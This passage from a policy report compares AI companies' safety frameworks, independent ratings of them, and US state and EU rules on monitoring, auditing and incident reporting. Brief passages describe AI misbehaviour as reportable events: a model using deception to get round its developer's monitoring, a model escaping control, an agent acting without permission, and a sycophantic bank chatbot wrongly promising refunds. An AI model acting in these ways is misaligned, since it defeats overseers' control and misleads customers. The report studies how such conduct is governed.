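Internal audit is almost absent from the frameworks. Seven of the twelve companies score zero: OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver and Cohere. The larger of these companies presumably employ internal auditors, but their frameworks give those auditors no role. Microsoft gets the highest score, 50%, for placing its framework under the company's independent internal audit. It is unclear whether those auditors would examine the risks or only check that staff had followed procedure.

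More companies make some commitment to **external audit**, though the median score is 10%. G42 promises annual outside audits of its compliance with its framework. Anthropic promises roughly annual reviews but limits them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes." A reviewer could therefore confirm that Anthropic wrote the required safety report without judging whether the report was right. OpenAI requires outsiders to validate its security controls but does not commit to an audit of its compliance with the whole framework. All twelve companies score zero on a related criterion, a commitment to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.

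Stelling and colleagues looked for a detailed account of how a company would respond to **incidents**, including how it would limit harm and share information. NVIDIA scores 75% because it promises regular safety drills to test its emergency plans. xAI scores 50% because it describes its responses in more detail than most companies but keeps discretion over every step. Four companies score zero.

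The study has no separate criterion for reporting incidents. The closest is information sharing, but the commitments that score highly on it are mostly about warnings. For example, Anthropic gets 90% for promising to notify the US government if a model needs stronger protections, and to share findings about dangerous capabilities with safety institutes and other companies. These promises could help prevent an incident, but neither is a commitment to tell anyone that a model has already caused harm.

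### Objections to the scores

The study rates what companies have written, which may differ from what they do. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. A company with good safety practices but a short policy can also score lower than its practices merit. *Second key update* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, presents findings from the International AI Safety Report and warns that companies can be inconsistent in implementing their frameworks.

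Stelling and colleagues accept this limit, but argue that companies should document these practices publicly anyway. That is a good argument if a framework is meant for accountability, since outsiders can hardly hold a company to a practice it never promised. It is less persuasive if a framework is mainly meant to help staff learn as they go. In that case, a phrase such as "as appropriate" may be sensible, but it lowers a framework's score in the study.

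The scores also reflect the presence of a commitment more than its quality. A company could earn full marks for external audit and then hire auditors who lack expertise, or set a clear capability threshold so high that dangerous models never reach it. Detail can also raise a score. Amazon, which describes its security measures over nearly three pages, gets 74% for them, far ahead of any other company. Some of that detail is useful, such as the named encryption standards, but it does not prove that the measures would prevent theft.

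Borrowing standards from older industries is the most debatable choice. Aviation and nuclear power developed their methods over decades and learned from accidents. AI companies have had only a few years, and their products change much faster than reactors do. Anthropic's experience (2026) supports this objection for numerical thresholds. The company reports that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests alone don't show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

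The objection is much weaker for internal audit, which requires no new science. A company can ask auditors who don't report to the model's developers to check whether it ran the tests it promised. Stelling and colleagues describe their benchmark as aspirational, so 34% shouldn't be read like an exam mark. But on any scale, a zero on internal audit means that the framework contains no commitment to it.

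Some of the low scores also reflect differences in purpose. METR notes that NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise risks in particular areas of use, while most of the others focus on catastrophes. Cohere, which comes last, explicitly excludes nuclear risks and AI systems that copy themselves because it considers the evidence immature. But it has the clearest process of the twelve for ranking risks by likelihood and severity. Its last place is fair as a measure of preparation for catastrophe, the subject of the Seoul pledge, but a business choosing a supplier for ordinary office software may have other priorities.

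A company's score can depend more on the rating criteria than on what its policy says. In an earlier rating, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence scored companies' policies against 42 practices listed by the UK government, and the best company met 82% of them. The top score in the later rating was less than half that, but the two ratings used different criteria, so the drop doesn't show that companies became less safe.

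### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers much more than safety frameworks. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six domains. Each expert graded only some domains and decided how much weight to give each indicator. No company got more than a C+ overall.

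One of the six domains is safety frameworks. Five companies appear both there and in SaferAI's study:

| Company | SaferAI overall | Index grade for frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |

The order is the same except for Meta and Google DeepMind, which are one point apart in SaferAI's study. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators for this domain and drew on its evidence. The experts chose their own grades, but they judged much of the same material.

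Both sets of raters also criticize companies for rarely setting numerical thresholds and often leaving it unclear who can stop a release. The index's reviewers object that OpenAI's leaders can override the company's Safety Advisory Group. Stelling and colleagues note this too, but give OpenAI 90% for having such a committee. One of the index's reviewers found "no formal audit" at Google DeepMind, consistent with the company's scores of 10% for both internal and external audit in SaferAI's study. The index's evidence ends on 3 June 2026, before outside evaluators began working inside some of these companies.

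The index also assesses how companies handle incidents. One indicator covers their commitments to report serious incidents to governments and their record of doing so, and another covers how they responded to harm that their products caused or allegedly caused. Reviewers said that Alibaba Cloud had "properly addressed" a case in which an AI agent acted without permission. They also credited the Chinese company Z.ai with some meaningful infrastructure for responding to incidents, although it has published no framework. A rating based only on frameworks would miss both findings. However, the index publishes grades only for whole domains, so readers can't compare companies' grades on incident handling alone.

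Some indicators favour companies that engage with the institute or share its outlook. Companies can gain credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement that called for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Both indicators belong to the information-sharing domain, so they don't directly affect the grades for frameworks. The index gives OpenAI's overall grade as a C in its table and a C+ in its text, although the score is 2.28 in both.

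eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) calls the index more useful for judging a vendor's governance than for ranking products.

### How companies have changed their frameworks

Two companies rewrote their policies while SaferAI was scoring them. In its February 2025 draft, xAI said it would notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases. By August, it had changed this to say that it "may" do so. Google DeepMind's earlier version listed what its monitoring after release should draw on, including incidents of misuse and continued testing of safeguards. The September 2025 version refers only to "post-market monitoring". Stelling and colleagues lowered the scores in both cases. They point out that a company may improve its practice while shortening its policy, but outsiders can't tell whether it has done so if it publishes no explanation.

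Anthropic made the largest change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version SaferAI scored, was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had promised since the first version to pause if it could not implement the required protections before a model reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, drops that unilateral promise.

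Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. It also argues that no company could meet some of the strictest requirements alone, citing as an example a RAND report's finding that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

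The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to follow the industry recommendations only where it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It also publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and will publicly grade itself against them. Every three to six months it will publish a Risk Report on its released models and on internal models that pose significant extra risks. Outside experts must review these reports in some circumstances, though Anthropic said in February that its current models did not yet require this.

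The Risk Reports improve monitoring because Anthropic must regularly explain in them how its models' abilities, the threats and the safeguards fit together. But they don't replace a commitment to pause. A reader may learn from a report that protections are inadequate and still have no promise from Anthropic that it will stop.

One of the index's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board." According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause. The reviewers are concerned that each company now has a reason to relax when its competitors do. Anthropic's argument depends on the claim that a pause by one company would achieve little. This is plausible if several competitors are close behind, but less convincing for a company with a clear lead, which could wait for a while.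 Either way, a pledge to pause offers little protection if it lapses when competitors are careless, because that is when people would most want it.

Under the rubric from Alaga and colleagues, the new policy could well score lower on credibility and higher on feasibility, since Anthropic is more likely to keep the promises that remain. The change would have little effect on Anthropic's score from SaferAI. Anthropic got 50% on the criterion for pausing, which carries 3.25% of the total weight, so even a fall to zero would lower its overall score by only about 1.6 points. That would be just enough to put OpenAI first if nothing else changed, although Anthropic might regain some of the points through the Risk Reports.

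Other changes have broadened what the frameworks cover. The institute reports that Google DeepMind's updated framework now addresses manipulation, misalignment and models used inside the company, and that Meta has added provisions on loss of control, which SaferAI had found missing from its policy.

Anthropic issued three further versions between April and May 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July. The 34% in SaferAI's study therefore describes a policy that Anthropic has since replaced five times. SaferAI also updated its own ratings in July, according to the Future of Life Institute.

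## What standards and laws require on monitoring, auditing and incidents

Anthropic could keep rewriting its safety framework because it was the company's own policy, but a company has less say over a standard it wants to be certified against, and it can't rewrite a law. Several laws now set deadlines for reporting AI incidents, and one requires outside audits. But the strictest duties apply only to developers of the largest models and mostly concern disasters, so they would do little for the bank whose chatbot wrongly promised refunds.

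Three of the laws come from American states and share much of their wording. California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025, and its text is in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's law is the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly).

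Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them once they are on the market, and Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. Article 55 sets duties for developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The EU's voluntary code of practice explains in more detail how these developers can meet their duties.

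### The main texts side by side

The table covers what happens after an incident, because incident duties have the clearest triggers and deadlines. M means the text only mentions the point, R means it requires something without explaining how, and P means it requires something with enough detail to act on, such as a definition, a time limit or a named recipient. For a voluntary document, "requires" refers to what organisations are expected to do if they choose to follow it.

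| Text | Who must act | Trigger | Deadline | Who is told | Outside check | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's framework and generative-AI profile | The organisation, which assigns its own roles (R) | "Incidents and errors", undefined (M) | None | "Relevant AI actors, including affected communities" (R) | Independent assessors or internal experts (M) | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation seeking certification (R) | Incidents, as the organisation defines them (M) | None | Users of the system (R) | Certifying body audits the management system (P) | Only by choice or contract |
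| ALTAI | The project team (M) | Risks and weaknesses that people report (M) | None | The team itself (M) | Asks whether outsiders could audit the system (M) | No |
| EU AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 (2024 text) | Providers of high-risk systems (R) | A serious incident, which the Act defines (P) | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure (P) | National market surveillance authority (P) | Outside assessment before release, for some systems (R) | Yes |
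| EU AI Act, Article 55 (2024 text) | Developers of models with systemic risk (R) | A serious incident (R) | Promptly, with no number of days (R) | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities (P) | The AI Office may evaluate a model (M) | Yes |
| EU code of practice | Signatories with such models (R) | Serious incidents, sorted by type (P) | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on type (P) | The AI Office (P) | Outside evaluators, with exceptions (R) | No, but a way to show compliance |
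| California SB 53 | Frontier developers (R) | "Critical safety incident" (P) | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger (P) | Office of Emergency Services (P) | Large developers describe their use of third parties (M) | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers (R) | The same (P) | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger (P) | An office in the Department of Financial Services (P) | The same as California (M) | Yes |
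| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers (R) | The same (P) | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger (P) | State emergency agency and Attorney General (P) | Annual independent audit of large developers (P) | Yes |

The standards and laws differ most in their deadlines. NIST, ISO/IEC 42001 and ALTAI set none, whereas the code and all the laws except Article 55 give a number of hours or days. Only ISO/IEC 42001 and the Illinois law set out a procedure for outside checks. The first checks how an organisation manages AI, and the second checks whether a developer obeys a law about catastrophes.

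Some of these marks are debatable. A strict reader might say that NIST only mentions whom to tell, because "relevant AI actors" could be almost anyone.

### What the voluntary standards ask for

NIST's framework deals with monitoring and incidents in several places. These are the subcategories that matter most, with the numbers NIST gives them:

| Subcategory | What NIST asks for |
|---|---|
| GOVERN 1.5 | Monitoring and periodic review of the risk management process, at a frequency the organisation decides |
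| GOVERN 4.3 | Practices that enable testing, the identification of incidents and the sharing of information |
| GOVERN 6.2 | Contingency plans for failures in high-risk data or AI systems from third parties |
| MEASURE 2.4 | Monitoring of a system's behaviour in production |
| MEASURE 3.1 | Regular tracking of known, unanticipated and emerging risks |
| MANAGE 2.3 | Procedures for responding to a previously unknown risk |
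| MANAGE 2.4 | Means of switching off a system that misbehaves, with someone responsible for doing so |
| MANAGE 3.2 | Monitoring of pre-trained models as part of regular maintenance |
| MANAGE 4.1 | Monitoring plans that cover users' input, appeals, incident response, recovery and changes to the system |
| MANAGE 4.2 | Measurable improvements as part of system updates |
| MANAGE 4.3 | Communication about incidents and errors, and processes for tracking and recovering from them |

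GOVERN 1.5 concerns the risk management process, so an organisation could satisfy it by reviewing its policies every quarter without ever checking a chatbot's answers. MEASURE 2.4 covers monitoring of the system itself.

Several of the others fit the bank's case well. Under GOVERN 6.2, the bank would have a plan for a fault in its supplier's product, but only if it had classed the chatbot as high-risk. Under MANAGE 3.2, the supplier would monitor the model beneath the chatbot, and MANAGE 4.1 includes planning for changes to the system. A bank and a supplier that took these seriously would probably have caught the refund problem sooner, but they would have had to decide for themselves how many answers to check and how soon to tell customers.

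ISO/IEC 42001 has a similar weakness. In a crosswalk to the standard's final draft, NIST matches its GOVERN 1.5 subcategory to the clauses on risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment. These clauses require an organisation to repeat its assessments, but not to measure a system every day. A separate control covers operating and monitoring a system, and another requires a plan for telling users about incidents, but an organisation may leave out a control if it can justify doing so.

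The standard is stricter about audits. A certified organisation must conduct internal audits at planned intervals, in addition to the certifying body's visits. Most of the frontier safety frameworks that SaferAI rated contain no such commitment.

ALTAI's questions are useful prompts. They include whether outsiders can report weaknesses in the system and whether independent auditors could examine it, but a team can answer no to both and still go ahead.

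### How profiles adapt a general framework

NIST keeps its framework general on purpose and relies on profiles to adapt it to one kind of system, use or sector. A profile usually keeps NIST's functions and numbering and adds guidance under each subcategory that applies. *AI RMF 1.0* describes profiles in its last main section, and NIST AI 600-1 is the companion profile for generative AI.

This profile is more concrete than the main framework, though not always helpfully. *Manage 4*, a summary on the compliance website myctrl.tools, lists the profile's actions for monitoring after release, which include working with outside researchers and considering software that gauges users' feelings about the content they receive. That software would probably have missed the bank's problem, because customers tend to respond positively when promised a refund. The website labels the actions "requirements",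 although NIST only suggests them. A supplier that copies such a list into its sales material could easily mislead a buyer.

The best argument that general frameworks can cover large models is *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, which Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) wrote at the University of California, Berkeley, mainly for developers of large, state-of-the-art models. It builds on NIST's framework and on ISO/IEC 23894, a standard for AI risk management. A companion document maps its guidance to other standards and to laws such as the AI Act.

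Barrett and colleagues take on several of the difficulties that make these models hard to assess:

- A developer can't list every use of its model, so it should identify reasonably foreseeable uses, misuses and abuses (under MAP 1.1).
- Many products may share one model, so the developer should consider whether the same failure could occur in several important fields at once (MAP 5.1).
- Some risks have no good measure yet. The developer should track the important ones anyway (MEASURE 3.2).
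- Responsibility gets lost between companies. Each organisation should therefore take on the tasks for which it has enough information and ability to act, or far more than others in the supply chain (GOVERN 2.1).

The guidance on responsibility is especially useful in the bank's case. Only the model developer had both versions of the model, so it should have compared their behaviour before releasing the update. The bank was responsible for checking answers against its own terms, because it knew them. NIST's main framework calls for organisations to document who is responsible for what, but it has no rule for dividing the work between companies.

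Barrett and colleagues also tell developers to set limits on the risk they will tolerate, and to review all the high-priority steps before deciding whether to develop or release a model. These are among nine steps they call the minimum for anyone using the profile. The profile also gives independent auditing as an example of how to reduce risk.

The minimum is weaker on what happens after release. It includes MANAGE 2.3 and 2.4, which cover responding to an unknown risk and switching a system off. It doesn't include MEASURE 2.4, MANAGE 4.1 or MANAGE 4.3, the subcategories on monitoring a running system and telling people about incidents. The full profile has guidance on MANAGE 4, but a developer could meet the minimum without using it.

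Barrett and colleagues also acknowledge that the profile doesn't contain all the guidance that a product in a particular industry may need, so the bank would not find instructions in it for testing answers about overdraft fees. They leave agentic systems for a later version. The profile shows that a general framework can cover a general-purpose model, at least on paper, but not whether one can cover a large group of agents or a long chain of suppliers.

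### What the American states require after an incident

The state laws define a frontier model as one trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company that trains one is a frontier developer, and it counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, and large ones must also publish a safety framework.

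Computing power is a convenient test because a company can work out in advance whether it will exceed the threshold. But it is a poor measure of danger, since a developer with better methods can build an equally capable model with less computing power. California's lawmakers seem to have expected this problem, and required the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

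#### What counts as a critical safety incident

The three laws define the term in the same way. It covers:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or their theft or alteration, if this results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

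A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control.

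The state laws set such high thresholds that the theft of a model's weights is not a critical safety incident if nobody is hurt. The EU's code of practice is stricter, giving signatories five days to report a serious security breach involving their model, whether or not anyone is injured. Deception is the only item on the states' list that requires no actual harm, so it is the closest these laws come to requiring reports of near misses.

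The EU's definition of a serious incident also covers much smaller events, including serious harm to one person's health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A hiring tool that illegally rejected women could qualify in the EU but would fall far below the American thresholds.

#### When the clock starts

California gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" an incident to report it. The other two states allow 72 hours. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, calls New York's shorter limit a marked departure from California's law. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

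When the reporting period starts may matter as much as how long it lasts. In Illinois, the 72 hours begin when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. New York's law includes the same trigger but offers an alternative, 72 hours from "a determination" that an incident has occurred, so a developer might argue that it is not late because it has not yet determined anything. The Illinois wording leaves less room for that argument. California's "discovering" is the vaguest, and a company could spend weeks investigating before it accepts that it has discovered an incident.

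The first report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. None of the three laws requires the developer to explain the cause or say what it has done to prevent a repeat, though the developer may add information later. Leaving these details out makes sense for a report due within three days, when engineers may not know the cause, but it is less sensible to have no duty to follow up. New York's regulator could address this, because the law lets it consider rules on what developers disclose after an incident.

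#### Who finds out

These reports go to a state agency, which may pass them to other parts of government. The public can't obtain them through freedom of information laws, but each state will publish a yearly summary of anonymised information, starting on 1 January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

The laws do not require developers to warn the businesses that use their models. If a fault appears in hundreds of products at once, a developer could meet its reporting deadline by telling an emergency agency in Sacramento, while the suppliers and banks that use the model remain unaware of the fault. There are good reasons to keep reports confidential, including the risk that a public report would teach attackers how to repeat the incident. But lawmakers could have required private warnings to customers, which would avoid most of that risk.

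Members of the public can also report incidents. An employee may be the only person outside management who knows about a reportable incident. Illinois protects employees who work on serious risks if they tell the authorities about a danger or a breach of the law. Large developers there must give those employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on any investigation.

#### Monitoring is mostly missing

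Each state lists ten topics that a large developer's framework must address, including security, incident response, the risks of using models inside the company and thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Monitoring a model after release is not one of them. Incident response implies some monitoring, since a company can hardly identify incidents without watching for them, but the laws don't specify what kind or how often.

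California's lawmakers wrote that incident reports "enable monitoring of the post-deployment impacts of artificial intelligence". The reports let government learn what has gone wrong across several companies, but they don't help a developer notice a problem in the first place.

The laws do require a fresh report when a developer releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. This requirement probably would not have helped the bank in May, when the developer updated the model behind its chatbot. The developer explains in its own framework how it decides which changes are substantial. The report covers the languages a model supports, its intended uses, any catastrophic risks and similar matters, so even a full report would be unlikely to mention that the new version was slightly more sycophantic.

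Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must do this every three months by default, but may propose a different schedule.

#### How the laws make company promises enforceable

In New York and Illinois, a large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. Only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue are covered, so a first fine would be at most about 0.2% of a year's revenue. For the biggest developers, the embarrassment would probably matter more than the fine.

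Making companies' promises enforceable helps outsiders, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A framework under which a company "may" retest a model is much harder to violate than one that commits it to retesting every six months. New York tries to counter this by requiring a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic, while California and Illinois require only a description of how the company "approaches" it.

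All three laws require a large developer to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to its framework. A company that weakened its framework today, as Google DeepMind and xAI did in 2025, would have to explain why, but the laws do not require the explanation to be a good one.

New York and Illinois both require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but the fines for failing to report apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer that hid an incident would break the law but not face these fines.

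### Independent audits in Illinois and Washington

The Illinois law is the first state law to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts it with earlier laws, which generally rely on what developers say about themselves.

From 1 January 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The rules deal with some familiar ways in which audits fail:

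| Problem | What the Illinois law requires |
|---|---|
| The auditor has a stake in the result | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the findings |
| The auditor lacks expertise | The firm must have experience of working with specialists in frontier-model safety |
| The company withholds evidence | The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents |
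| Nobody sees the findings | The company publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving them |
| Readers can't judge the work | The report lists the staff involved, the methods and any conflicts of interest |

When giving auditors access, the developer may protect its secrets by requiring them to work on its premises and forbidding them from copying documents or taking notes. These restrictions are understandable for information that could help someone steal a model, but an auditor who can't take notes will find it harder to defend a critical finding later.

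The more important limit is that auditors don't have to judge whether the framework is any good. They check whether the developer has complied with the section of the law on frameworks and public reports. They must also assess its internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the authority to make the framework work. But a company that sets a high threshold for danger can pass if it follows its own rules.

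The duty to report incidents is in a different section, which the audit doesn't directly cover. An auditor would still look at incident handling to some extent, because a framework must explain how the company identifies and responds to incidents. But the law doesn't clearly require auditors to search for incidents that the company should have reported and didn't. This may be an oversight. Elsewhere, the law lets developers follow equivalent federal rules instead, and one condition is that those rules require independent audits of incident reporting.

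The law also sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so a company could hire one in January 2028 and publish nothing for many months.

The White House has moved faster with a voluntary arrangement. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

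Auditors could be in place a year before Illinois requires them, which would help if the companies give them proper access. The deadlines are in an awkward order, because the companies must hire auditors a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. The accord is also voluntary, so a company that stops cooperating would break a public promise but would not break the law.

### The EU's rules and their postponement

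The EU has the most complete set of duties after release, but many have not yet taken effect. Under the 2024 text of the AI Act, a provider of a high-risk system must have a plan to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. Among the texts in the table, this is the only legal duty that deals at all directly with the problem of many agents, though it doesn't specify how to do the analysis.

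Article 26 of the Act also requires deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, to monitor it according to the provider's instructions and to inform the provider and the authorities of a serious incident. This creates part of the reporting channel the bank lacked, from the user of a system back to the company that built it.

Whether these duties apply depends on how a system is used. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists high-risk uses such as credit scoring, sorting job applications and marking exams, along with safety components in transport and medical robots. A bank could therefore have detailed duties for the system that decides on loans, but it would not have them for a chatbot that answers customers' questions about fees, because that use is not on the list.

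#### Which rules moved

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law dated 8 July, delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028, as negotiators had agreed in May. The law came into force on 27 July, six days before the rules were originally due to start.

Missing standards were one reason. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first of the required standards, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still working on the rest. A company that follows an official EU standard is presumed to have met the matching legal duties. The code of practice for general-purpose models doesn't provide that presumption, so a signatory may still have to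 show that it complies with the Act.

Despite the delay, providers' duties to monitor their systems and report incidents have formally begun. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the Act's list of exceptions to the general start date of 2 August 2026. The list postpones the main rules for high-risk systems, including Article 26, but not the chapter that contains the monitoring and reporting duties (Articles 72 and 73). These duties probably have little effect yet, because the rules that decide which systems count as high-risk don't apply until December 2027.

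General-purpose models are on an earlier timetable. Article 55 of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. The Act's 2024 text presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws, so some models could be subject to the European duties but not the state laws.

#### When each duty begins

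The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law sets no later date for incident reports, so that duty should start the same day, a year before the audits.

| Date | What begins or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose models, including Article 55 |
| 1 January 2026 | California's SB 53 |
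| 2 August 2026 | EU enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models |
| 31 December 2026 | Six companies' deadline for hiring auditors under the White House accord |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act and incident reporting in Illinois |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum standards for internal controls under the accord |
| 2 December 2027 | EU rules for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 1 January 2028 | Published frameworks and annual audits in Illinois |
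| 2 August 2028 | EU rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

### Which companies gain and which are left out

The new laws most strengthen oversight of the largest developers, some of which had no plan for escalating incidents in their own frameworks. Large developers covered by the state laws must now explain how they will respond to incidents and report them to a named agency by a fixed deadline. In Illinois, an outside party will check compliance with at least the first of these duties from 2028. Monitoring requirements remain the weakest, because the American laws barely mention monitoring and the EU's clearest duty covers high-risk systems rather than the models they are built on. The code of practice calls on signatories to monitor their models after release, but signing is voluntary.

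Smaller companies that train frontier models have fewer duties. They must report incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but the states don't require them to have a safety framework or an audit. Lawmakers presumably wanted to spare young companies the cost. There may be few such companies, since training at this scale is expensive, but their models can be as dangerous as those of larger companies.

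Most AI suppliers don't train frontier models. The supplier that built the bank's chatbot on someone else's model has no incident duty under the state laws, and its product isn't classed as high-risk in Europe. It may still benefit from the EU rules on general-purpose models. Article 53 of the 2024 text requires a model's developer to give companies that build on the model up-to-date information about its abilities and limits. The supplier should therefore have heard something about the May update, but the article doesn't require it to tell the bank.

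Small providers of high-risk systems will have to monitor and report like other providers. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the amending law simplifies their paperwork. That should help a firm with ten employees, although finding someone to carry out the monitoring plan every week will probably be harder than writing it.

Deployers have the least to rely on. European organisations that use high-risk systems will get duties and a reporting channel in December 2027. Other deployers have voluntary standards, their contracts and any other laws that apply to their industry. The bank could borrow from the new laws when it next negotiates with its supplier. It might ask for notice before the model changes, access to the old version for a few weeks afterwards, and a warning within 72 hours if another customer reports a serious fault. A large bank could probably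 get these terms, but a small one buying a standard product may have to accept whatever the supplier offers and do more of the checking itself.

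## What practitioners report about monitoring and auditing deployed systems

Many organisations struggle to monitor and audit the AI systems they have deployed, often for reasons that a better framework would not fix, such as another company owning the log files.

The fullest account is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in March as NIST AI 800-4. It catalogues the difficulties of monitoring rather than explaining how to do it.

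### How NIST collected the evidence

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025 for 33 federal staff, 26 outside experts and 157 people from a wider consortium. These figures add up to 216, but the methods appendix gives a total of more than 250. At the largest workshop, attendees had to propose their own categories of monitoring before they saw NIST's draft, a sensible way to stop the draft from shaping their answers.

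The team also reviewed 87 papers that described a real case of monitoring or advanced monitoring methods. Two reviewers sorted the workshop remarks and excerpts from the papers by theme, but the study gives no figure for how closely they agreed. Nobody recorded the workshops, so the quotations come from notes.

"Practitioner" is a loose description of the people who attended. At the largest workshop, about 84 of the 157 called themselves academic researchers, twice as many as the 42 or so who deployed or distributed AI systems. (People could choose more than one role.)

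### Six categories of monitoring

Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories. The measurements in this table are examples of what each could mean for the bank's chatbot.

| Category | What it checks | Example for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of sampled answers about fees that match the bank's terms |
| Operations | Whether the service stays available and consistent | Minutes of downtime per month |
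| Human factors | How people and the system interact, and whether the output is clear and useful | Share of customers who give up and ask for a member of staff |
| Security | Whether attackers can exploit or misuse the system | Share of test attacks that extract another customer's details |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and policies | Conversations per 10,000 that break the model developer's usage policy |
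| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people's lives | Difference between groups of customers in how often wrong answers cost them money |

Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. A chatbot that wrongly promises refunds has a functionality problem, but sycophancy, its likely cause, fell under human factors in the workshop discussions. Incident monitoring has no category of its own because the researchers treat it as a method that applies to all six.

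Operations and compliance got the least attention in both the workshops and the literature. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, while security made up a larger share of the literature. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors. That is plausible, but small differences mean little because each workshop remark counts separately, while a paper counts once per category however much it contains.

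Organisations don't necessarily neglect the categories that get little discussion. Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 91 people who work with such systems. Response time, which belongs under operations, was their second priority after model performance. Engineers have monitored servers for decades, so they may find less to debate about operations. That explanation fits compliance less well. The problems that attendees raised there were mostly about what to monitor, which suggests that many organisations have yet to turn their legal duties into something they can measure.

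### Obstacles that grow with scale

#### Detecting drift without known right answers

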